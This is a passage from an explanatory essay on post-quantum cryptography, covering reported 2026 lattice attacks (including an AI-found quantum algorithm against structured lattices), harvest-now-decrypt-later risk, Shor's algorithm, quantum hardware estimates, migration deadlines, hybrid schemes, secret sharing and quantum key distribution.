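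Plain LWE uses random coefficients, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 262,144 numbers. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, needs only 1,024 because its coefficients follow a repeating pattern. It groups the 512 unknowns into two polynomials with *n* = 256 coefficients each, which follow the same rule as HAWK's, ζⁿ = −1. One polynomial then determines a 256 × 256 block of coefficients, so four polynomials describe all the equations. A lattice with this pattern is a *module lattice*, and the number of polynomials in the secret is its rank, *k*. LWE with this pattern is called Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when *k* is 1.

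Several recent algorithms attack LWE on ordinary computers. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, bases one on the ETH refutation. The document names ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting from" the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack rewrites structured LWE as the kind of network that OpenAI's appendix method can handle, and runs in subexponential time when the errors are small enough. This result depends on OpenAI's theorem being correct, and OpenAI's method starts to help only at sizes so large that the document gives no point at which the attack would overtake existing ones.

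*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that affects even plain LWE and doesn't rely on ETH. Its running time is 2 to the power Θ(*n*/ln ln *n*), provided the errors are very small or the modulus is very large. The divisor ln ln *n* grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 512 unknowns to 3 for about 500 million. Hu says the analysis requires independent random coefficients, so it doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM. A subexponential attack alone is therefore not a reason to abandon a scheme.

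### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

The algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November reduces the asymptotic running time much further, but it needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, had studied the results since Anthropic shared them with several members on 16 November. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as *n* to the power poly(*k*) log *n*, where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank *k*. The algorithm applies to module lattices where ζⁿ = −1 and *n* is a power of two, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

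For a fixed rank, this is *n* to the power *O*(log *n*). This running time is *quasi-polynomial*: it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The table leaves out the hidden constants.

| *n* | *n* to the power log₂ *n* | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 512 | 2⁸¹ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

Doubling *n* from 512 to 1,024 adds only 19 bits to the attacker's work, whereas before November cryptographers expected it to roughly double the number of bits. The speed-up comes from the repeating pattern, and Anthropic found no comparable quantum attack on plain LWE.

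### From 2⁶⁴ to more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰

CIRG estimates that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, attacking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That is far above the 2⁶⁴ steps in the first row of the table, which looks alarming because both standards use *n* = 256 and 2⁶⁴ isn't a large number in cryptography.

The table's formula omits poly(*k*), the constant in the exponent, and all the ordinary polynomial factors. Since 256 is 2⁸, a cost of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 256¹²⁵, whereas the table has 256⁸. The omitted factors must therefore multiply the exponent by more than 15. If poly(*k*) were *k*⁴, for example, that would be enough, since it would contribute a factor of 16 at *k* = 2.

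CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, so the figure describes the best version anyone had found by the end of November and doesn't rule out a more efficient one. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of qubits the attack would need, citing three researchers who had reviewed the paper. Qubits and operations are different quantities, but either figure would make the attack physically impossible in its present form.

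ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256. The older attacks depend mainly on the total number of unknowns, *k* × *n*, so doubling either one roughly doubles their exponent. For the new attack, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by only about a quarter. Doubling *k* from 2 to 4, as in the move from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024, would raise it 16-fold if poly(*k*) were *k*⁴. Because these standards fix *n*, a formula that describes growth in *n* can't show that any version of them is weak.

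The designers chose a fixed *n* for efficiency, since programmers can reuse the same fast arithmetic at every level. The fixed *n* protects the standards only against this kind of scaling. An attacker who found a way to exploit the pattern at *n* = 256 with much less computation could threaten every level, because they all use that value.

### Who has checked the lattice results

Martin reported on 1 December that no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. Anthropic published Lean versions of them, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. CIRG's members had two weeks to review the results and called their statement an initial assessment.

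The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, on the further difficulty that the machines these findings target don't exist yet. Researchers could test the HAWK attack by recovering a key, but for the quantum algorithm they have only the proof and a count of operations that they can't check by running it.

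Earlier in 2026, Simon claimed an even stronger attack in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. In the dihedral coset problem, a quantum computer must find a number hidden in a supply of specially prepared quantum states. Oded Regev had shown that an efficient solution could also be used to solve important lattice problems, so Simon's algorithm would have broken both plain and structured LWE. CIRG expressed confidence in plain LWE six months or less later, which is incompatible with Simon's claim. Neither Simon's paper nor Anthropic's reports a test run, but Anthropic's has a Lean proof.

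The other three papers that Anthropic released support the security of unstructured lattices, which have no repeating pattern. CIRG says the papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography based on these lattices, and calls the findings "meaningful evidence" for its security against quantum computers. Anthropic says the papers increased its confidence in this kind of cryptography. It also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured.

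When models fail to find an attack on a scheme, the failure is stronger evidence of security the harder they searched. In CryptanalysisBench, models often gave up early on strong schemes. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a scheme withstood a long attack or was barely examined.

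### How much confidence structured lattices deserve

Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company says it tried and failed to extend the algorithm into a practical threat to widely used schemes. But it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, and describes the result as "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in future.

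The headline's phrase comes from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company and thought the release had frightened people for no reason. He is right about the systems now in use. But cryptographers had believed that even a quantum computer would need exponential time for these problems, and one reviewer told NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". One argument in favour of structured lattices no longer holds, although the known attacks on them still need as much computation as before.

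Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. He still welcomed the attempt, because he thinks people will trust cryptography more only if it is attacked by people with the best AI models. Scott Aaronson was more worried. He spoke of "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography" and thought the findings pointed to a weakness that technology might eventually exploit, given how quickly AI is producing discoveries in mathematics.

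Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called the results "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* explains that he is concerned about *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The efficient schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, use structured lattices. The GSW scheme relies on plain LWE but is very inefficient. Buterin therefore wants researchers to develop alternatives, and suggests hiding a computation inside an object of about a gigabyte. People who only need to agree on a key could switch to plain LWE if they accept larger messages, but those who compute on encrypted data have no comparable fallback.

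The lattice algorithm and the two refutations of ETH fit part of AI Frontiers' argument that AI could end encryption. That argument relied on models getting a clear signal when an attack works or fails. Proof checkers such as Lean provide a similarly clear signal about whether a proof is valid. AI systems have now overturned two beliefs about hardness that specialists had held for years, in both cases with a method that no person had found.

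The same evidence counts against the stronger claim that encryption as a whole is at risk. None of these algorithms reduces the computation needed to break a scheme in use, and the AI's results on unstructured lattices pointed towards greater security. Even if every structured lattice scheme failed, symmetric encryption would remain, as it does in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt. AI will more likely weaken some public-key schemes but not others, with the most neatly structured ones at greatest risk. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in The Free Press Journal that designers should use AI when they develop future standards.

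### What a practical attack would need

Some subexponential algorithms have been useful in practice. Volunteers factored RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve, which takes about 2⁵⁹ steps on a number of that size by the standard formula. Trying divisors one by one would take about 2²¹³ steps. The sieve's exponent grows roughly as the square root of the number's length, so the saving is large even for numbers that people use in practice.

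The savings against 3-SAT grow much more slowly. To double √log *n*, log *n* must grow fourfold, which means raising *n* to its fourth power. Doubling a saving of *n*^0.1 would require *n* to grow only about a thousandfold.

Better constants can greatly reduce the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best known methods. Majdoddin (2026), working with Claude models, reported such an improvement in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* four days after Anthropic's announcement. In the easiest case, a formula with as many clauses as variables, the crossover fell from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so the improved algorithm is still useless in practice. Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified model of how much computation it needs, no algorithm built in the same general way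 can help with arbitrary 3-SAT formulas below about 2^6000 variables. A usable algorithm would therefore need a new idea as well as better constants.

No such limit is known for the lattice attack. Breaking ML-KEM-512 with 2¹²⁸ quantum operations would require reducing the exponent of 256 from more than 125 to 16. The attacker would also need a quantum computer able to run all those operations without an uncorrected error, and each one would take far more resources than an operation on an ordinary chip. The improvement would have to reduce the number of operations at *n* = 256, not only as *n* grows, perhaps by removing most of the dependence on *k*.

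CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The HAWK attack gives some reason for caution, since a person published a potentially much stronger one within the same week. But HAWK's attackers started from a method that already outperformed the earlier ones at the sizes in use.

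## Data that must stay secret for decades

Anthropic's lattice algorithm can't decrypt any message sent today. But some of these messages will still need to be secret in 2060, and an attacker can record them now and keep them until a better method appears. Although the owner of a leaking chip can replace it, nobody can re-encrypt a ciphertext that an attacker has already copied. Time is therefore the weakest of the five conditions for an unrecoverable secret.

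### Harvest now, decrypt later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone records encrypted traffic and waits for a way to read it. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data that need early protection.

Deleting temporary keys, as computers normally do in modern TLS, doesn't prevent an attacker from decrypting recorded traffic later. The recording includes the public values that the two computers exchanged to agree on a key, and these values determine the key. Anyone who learns to solve the mathematical problem of getting the key from them can recover it after it has been deleted.

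*Mosca's inequality*, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca, tests whether an organisation has started to change its encryption early enough. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the encryption it uses now. If *x* + *y* > *z*, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret. The test adds *x* and *y* because the organisation keeps sending vulnerable messages for *y* years, and the last of them must stay secret for another *x* years.

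Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 30 years, needs ten years to replace its encryption, and the current encryption will be broken in 15 years. Since 30 + 10 is more than 15, it is too late to protect everything. An attacker could read a record sent today for the last 15 of its 30 years, and one sent just before the switch for the last 25. Finishing the switch in three years would expose fewer records, but still some. A shop that also needs ten years to switch, but whose order details matter for only two, would have no sensitive data exposed by the same break, because 2 + 10 is less than 15.

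Nobody knows *z*, so it makes more sense to treat it as a probability. If an assumption has a two percent chance of failing in any given year, it has a 55 percent chance of failing within 40 years. At half a percent per year, the chance is 18 percent. The replacement encryption has its own *z*. Outsiders can follow much of the progress towards a large quantum computer, but a mathematical discovery can come without warning, and whoever makes it may keep it secret.

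### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

The best-understood threat to recorded traffic is the quantum algorithm that Peter Shor introduced in 1994, which breaks both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by finding a repeating pattern. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how to get the prime factors of an RSA number *N* by *order finding*, which means finding how many copies of a number must be multiplied together modulo *N* before the result is 1.

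Take *N* = 77, the product from the earlier factoring example. The powers of 2 modulo 77 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51 and so on, and they first reach 1 at the 30th power. Halfway there, the 15th power is 43. The square of 43 must therefore leave remainder 1, so 77 divides 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44. It divides neither bracket alone, so each shares one prime with it: 42 shares 7, and 44 shares 11. (For some starting numbers this fails, and the attacker picks another.)

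An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find the 30. For a 2,048-bit number, the sequence is usually far too long to follow step by step. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of an enormous number of exponents and computes all the corresponding powers together. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform, because measuring the powers directly would return only a random one. The transform makes the amplitudes cancel except near evenly spaced values. The spacing depends on the length of the repeating pattern, so a few runs are enough to work out that length.

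In elliptic-curve cryptography, an attacker knows the fixed point *P* and the public key *Q* = *kP*, and wants the private key *k*. A quantum computer computes the sum *aP* + *bQ* for many values of *a* and *b*. Raising *a* by *k* and lowering *b* by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, because *kP* and *Q* are the same point. The sum therefore repeats at a fixed step in *a* and *b*, and finding that step reveals *k*. AES has no known pattern of this kind, so a quantum attacker must use Grover's search, which is much slower.

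### How large a quantum computer an attacker needs

Estimates of the necessary hardware have fallen quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) collects the main figures for superconducting machines, including one for 256-bit curves from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives estimates for machines that use individual atoms as qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures.

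| Target | Date of estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-2048 | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 67,000 to 102,000 | – |
| RSA-2048 | October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit curve | March 2026 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
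| 256-bit curve | March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 19,000 to 26,000 | – |
| 256-bit curve | October 2026 | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The lowest figures rely on hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, very rare, so error correction needs fewer physical qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues assume about 100 years between bit flips, which they acknowledge is far longer than anything measured so far. With one flip an hour, their estimate for RSA-2048 roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits. Most of Pappalardo's team work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, and the researchers behind the neutral-atom estimates own shares in Oratomic, a quantum computing company. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) says that no published estimate accounts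 for how widely measured error rates vary, although the number of qubits depends heavily on those rates.

According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), quantum computers in 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the largest demonstrations of error correction have produced fewer than 100 protected qubits. The RSA-2048 attack needs 1,433 protected qubits that can complete about 760 million Toffoli gates per run, for about ten runs.

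Better algorithms can narrow the gap without new hardware. *Quantum Horizon* compares a 2017 estimate of 230 billion Toffoli gates to break a 256-bit curve with a 2026 estimate of 70 to 90 million. The researchers who produced the 2026 figure withheld their circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits existed. In an open contest to improve the most expensive step, the best entry by late July had more than halved the reference design's score, though the two scores don't count resources in quite the same way. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted. A much more capable AI could therefore bring the break closer without building a machine, by shortening the calculation or improving error correction.

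One cryptographic system can be harder than another for ordinary computers to break but easier for quantum computers. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) notes that NIST rates a 256-bit curve as equal to RSA with a 3,072-bit number. Yet Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking the curve takes about one-thirteenth as many Toffoli gates per run as breaking the shorter RSA-2048.

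### Official deadlines

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, requires US federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signing data by the end of 2031. National security systems follow separate rules.

NIST followed in October with its final plan for retiring the old algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning agencies may use them only at their own risk, and will prohibit them after 2035. Symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security will still be allowed.

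Other governments and companies have chosen similar dates. The EU wants critical infrastructure to finish migrating by 2030, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports milestones between 2028 and 2030 in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK, and a target of 2029 at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late." Mosca's inequality supports her for data that must stay secret for decades, and even immediate migration would not protect traffic that attackers have already recorded.

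Replacing signatures is a little less urgent than replacing encryption because a signature hides nothing. To impersonate a website, an attacker has to forge its signature while browsers still trust the key, so breaking the key in 2045 won't let anyone impersonate the site in 2026. Long-lived documents are an exception, since a later forger could backdate a contract. NIST's SLH-DSA standard is one of the more conservative defenses against forgery because its signatures rely only on the security of a hash function, but it doesn't keep data secret.

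### Deleting data by destroying the key

Some claims that data no longer exists also depend on hardness assumptions. Many drives encrypt everything they store with a random key that never leaves the drive. The owner can wipe such a drive by having it destroy the key, a technique called *cryptographic erase*. This takes a moment, whereas overwriting 20 terabytes at 250 megabytes per second takes about 22 hours.

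Overwriting a file removes the trace, but destroying the key leaves all the ciphertext on the disk. Because the files are far longer than the key, the ciphertext almost certainly still determines both the files and the key. The files stay deleted only if nobody can break the cipher for as long as their contents matter.

Other copies of the key are the more immediate danger. If the drive once stored its key encrypted under the owner's password, and that copy survives, an attacker only has to guess the password. If a backup program encrypted the key with an RSA public key, a quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key and recover the files, even if the owner had destroyed the private key.

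NIST's current *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, September 2025) replaced the 2014 edition. NIST describes cryptographic erase as common across all encrypted media. According to Blancco, a seller of erasure software, physical destruction is appropriate under the guidance when other methods won't work, when the device is damaged or obsolete, or when the data is so sensitive that the owner needs the highest assurance. Destruction can mean shredding, pulverising, incinerating or melting, but shredding and pulverising are suitable only for the least sensitive data because modern devices store so much data in a small area. BitRaser, another seller, adds that advanced techniques may still read the undamaged parts of a broken device.

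Cryptographic erase is about as reliable as any encryption can be if the key was random, 256 bits long and never left the drive. An owner who doesn't want to depend on the cipher can also melt the drive, which destroys the ciphertext. Destroying the key is most useful when the owner can't destroy the drive. For example, if a cloud company holds backups in several countries, a customer can't melt its disks, but she can make every copy unreadable by destroying one key that only she held.

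### Using more than one hard problem

After the lattice result, CIRG recommended that organisations keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break those systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 2³³ Toffoli gates over all the runs, while the new attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM. CIRG also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, and *hybrids* that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise told Martin that moving to post-quantum cryptography should be the main goal.

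In a hybrid key agreement, two computers run two separate methods and hash the resulting secrets together to make one key. An attacker needs both secrets to compute the key. NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Ivezic reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) that vendors will be able to get hybrid products validated for federal use. Coker notes that hybrids need more computing resources.

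Much of the web already works this way. Martin reports that about 70 percent of Cloudflare's browser traffic uses ML-KEM, usually alongside an older algorithm. If an AI found a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers, the older algorithm would still protect recorded traffic until somebody built a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm. From then on, the traffic would depend on ML-KEM alone.

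A hybrid of two post-quantum schemes would avoid that weakness, but most alternatives to ML-KEM need longer messages. The table compares versions with similar security.

| Scheme | Hard problem | Public key, bytes | Ciphertext, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (X25519) | Discrete logarithm | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattice | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC | Structured error-correcting code | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |
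| FrodoKEM | Plain LWE | about 15,600 | about 15,700 |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting code without a repeating pattern | about 524,000 | about 160 |

Żarski and colleagues report that in March 2025 NIST chose HQC, not Classic McEliece, as a second standard for agreeing on keys. Spain accepts FrodoKEM alongside NIST's choices, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. HQC relies on a different hard problem from ML-KEM, but both use a repeating pattern to keep keys short. Since AI has so far done most damage to structured problems, FrodoKEM or Classic McEliece is the more cautious choice to pair with ML-KEM. A half-megabyte Classic McEliece key is a lot to send at the start of every web connection but very little for an archive encrypted once. CIRG urged NIST and other bodies to standardise more designs of different kinds, even if some are less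 efficient.

If two schemes each have a ten percent chance of failing over 30 years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one percent. A very capable AI makes independence less likely, because the same system could attack both schemes in the same month. The benefit of combining the two in a hybrid is therefore hard to quantify, but the hybrid is never weaker than the stronger scheme if its designers combine the secrets properly.

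CIRG also wants engineers to be able to replace a system's algorithms quickly, an ability NIST (2025) calls *crypto agility*. Żarski and colleagues cite HAWK's withdrawal as a reason to plan for such changes. A quick replacement limits how many messages an attacker can read, but it protects only those sent after the change.

People who can exchange 256-bit symmetric keys in person avoid Shor's algorithm and every attack on lattices or codes. But if each pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own key, the group has to exchange 499,500 keys.

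### Secret sharing and limited storage

Some methods can keep a secret for decades without assuming that any problem is hard, but each depends on a different assumption.

*Secret sharing* splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them are enough to rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently proposed it in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The owner draws a line that has height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 4. She gives each of three friends one of the points at positions 1, 2 and 3, where the heights are 0, 4 and 8. Any two friends can draw the line through their points and read its height at position 0. One friend alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets lies on exactly one line through his point.

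Over several decades, a thief might steal the shares one at a time. The friends can protect the secret by regularly adding a new random line that has height 0 at position 0. If the new line has a slope of 5, for example, their shares become 5, 3 and 1. The secret is still 7, but a thief who combines the old first share with the new second one gets 8. The friends must destroy their old shares each time. They must also deliver the shares by hand or with a one-time pad, because an attacker could record shares sent under ordinary encryption and read them if that encryption is later broken.

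The *bounded-storage model*, which Ueli Maurer introduced in 1992, assumes that a public source broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can store them. Two people who share a short key use it to select 100 positions in the broadcast and XOR the bits they find there, which gives them one secret bit. An attacker who saved a random half of the stream has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of having all 100 bits, and if she lacks even one, the result is random to her. Stealing the short key after the broadcast doesn't help her, because she can't recover the bits she didn't save.

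The practical problem is making the broadcast too large to store. A terabit-per-second stream produces about 11 petabytes in a day, which fits on a few hundred large disks. An intelligence agency could afford that many, so the source would have to be far faster, and the honest users would need equipment that could keep up.

### Quantum key distribution and Bernstein's objection

*Quantum key distribution*, or QKD, uses physics to detect an eavesdropper. In the best-known version, Alice sends Bob single photons, each encoding a random bit in one of two orientations, which she chooses at random. Bob also chooses an orientation at random to measure each photon. Afterwards, they announce their orientations and keep only the bits for which they chose the same one. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way has to guess the orientations too. When she guesses wrong, she disturbs the photon,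 so about a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. Alice and Bob compare a sample, discard everything if they find too many errors, and otherwise shorten the key to remove what she might have learned.

In *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?*, Bernstein (2018) disputes two claims that many researchers have made about quantum key distribution (QKD): that the laws of physics guarantee its security, and that an attacker has to act during the exchange because there is nothing useful to record. The security proofs assume that an eavesdropper can't observe what happens inside the sender's and receiver's equipment. But this equipment handles the secret bits as ordinary electrical signals, which produce radio waves.

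An attacker could therefore surround the building with radio receivers, cameras and microphones, store everything they pick up, and compute the key years later. This would be a form of "harvest now, decrypt later" that uses recorded signals instead of ciphertext. Bernstein estimates that storing a gigabyte per second would cost about a million dollars a year. Shielding and distance weaken the signals, but he argues that the cost of collecting them grows only polynomially with distance.

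Bernstein acknowledges that he has no experimental evidence that this attack works, and it might need far more receivers than anyone could build. He also supports the argument with the more speculative holographic principle, a conjecture that a distant surface encodes everything happening inside it. His narrower point, that a proof about photons doesn't cover the electronics that control them, is convincing. A proof about a cipher likewise doesn't cover the chip that runs it. The objection removes QKD's claimed guarantee but doesn't make QKD worse than other methods, because ordinary computers leak in the same way.

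Żarski and colleagues report that several national security agencies consider QKD suitable only for niche uses, because of its limited range, its reliance on trusted relay stations, and the difficulty of evaluating real devices. Alice and Bob also need another way to confirm that they are talking to each other. If they use digital signatures, the signatures only have to withstand attack during the exchange, which is an advantage for long-lived secrets. To keep that advantage, they must use the key as a one-time pad, because if they use it with AES, anyone who records the ciphertext could decrypt it later if AES is broken.

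### Which failures each option survives

Secrecy can fail through a new algorithm, a quantum computer or a stolen key, and an option that withstands one may not withstand the others. The table assumes that the attacker has already recorded any ciphertext.

| Option | New algorithm | Quantum computer | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit symmetric key | Survives unless the attack is on that cipher | Survives | Fails |
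| Elliptic curve with ML-KEM | Survives if only one of them breaks | Survives while ML-KEM does | Survives if both computers had deleted the temporary keys |
| ML-KEM with FrodoKEM or McEliece | Survives if only one of them breaks | Survives while either does | Survives if both computers had deleted the temporary keys |
| Replaceable algorithms | Protect later messages only | Protect later messages only | Protect nothing by themselves |
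| Destroying the key | Fails if the attack is on that cipher | Survives with a 256-bit key | Fails if the thief copied the key first |
| Secret sharing | Survives | Survives | Survives until the thief has enough shares |
| Bounded storage | Survives | Survives | Survives if the theft follows the broadcast |
| QKD with a one-time pad | Survives if the devices leaked too little | Survives if the devices leaked too little | Survives if both ends had deleted the key |
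| No record | Survives | Survives | No key exists |

Keeping no record is the only option that survives all three without relying on secure equipment or a limit on the attacker, but it also leaves the owner without the data. A hospital needs notes to treat patients, but it can stop collecting details it doesn't need and delete old scans before anyone copies them. People planning a merger can talk in a room without phones instead of using encrypted email. What they say then won't be in an attacker's archive, although they will still remember it.
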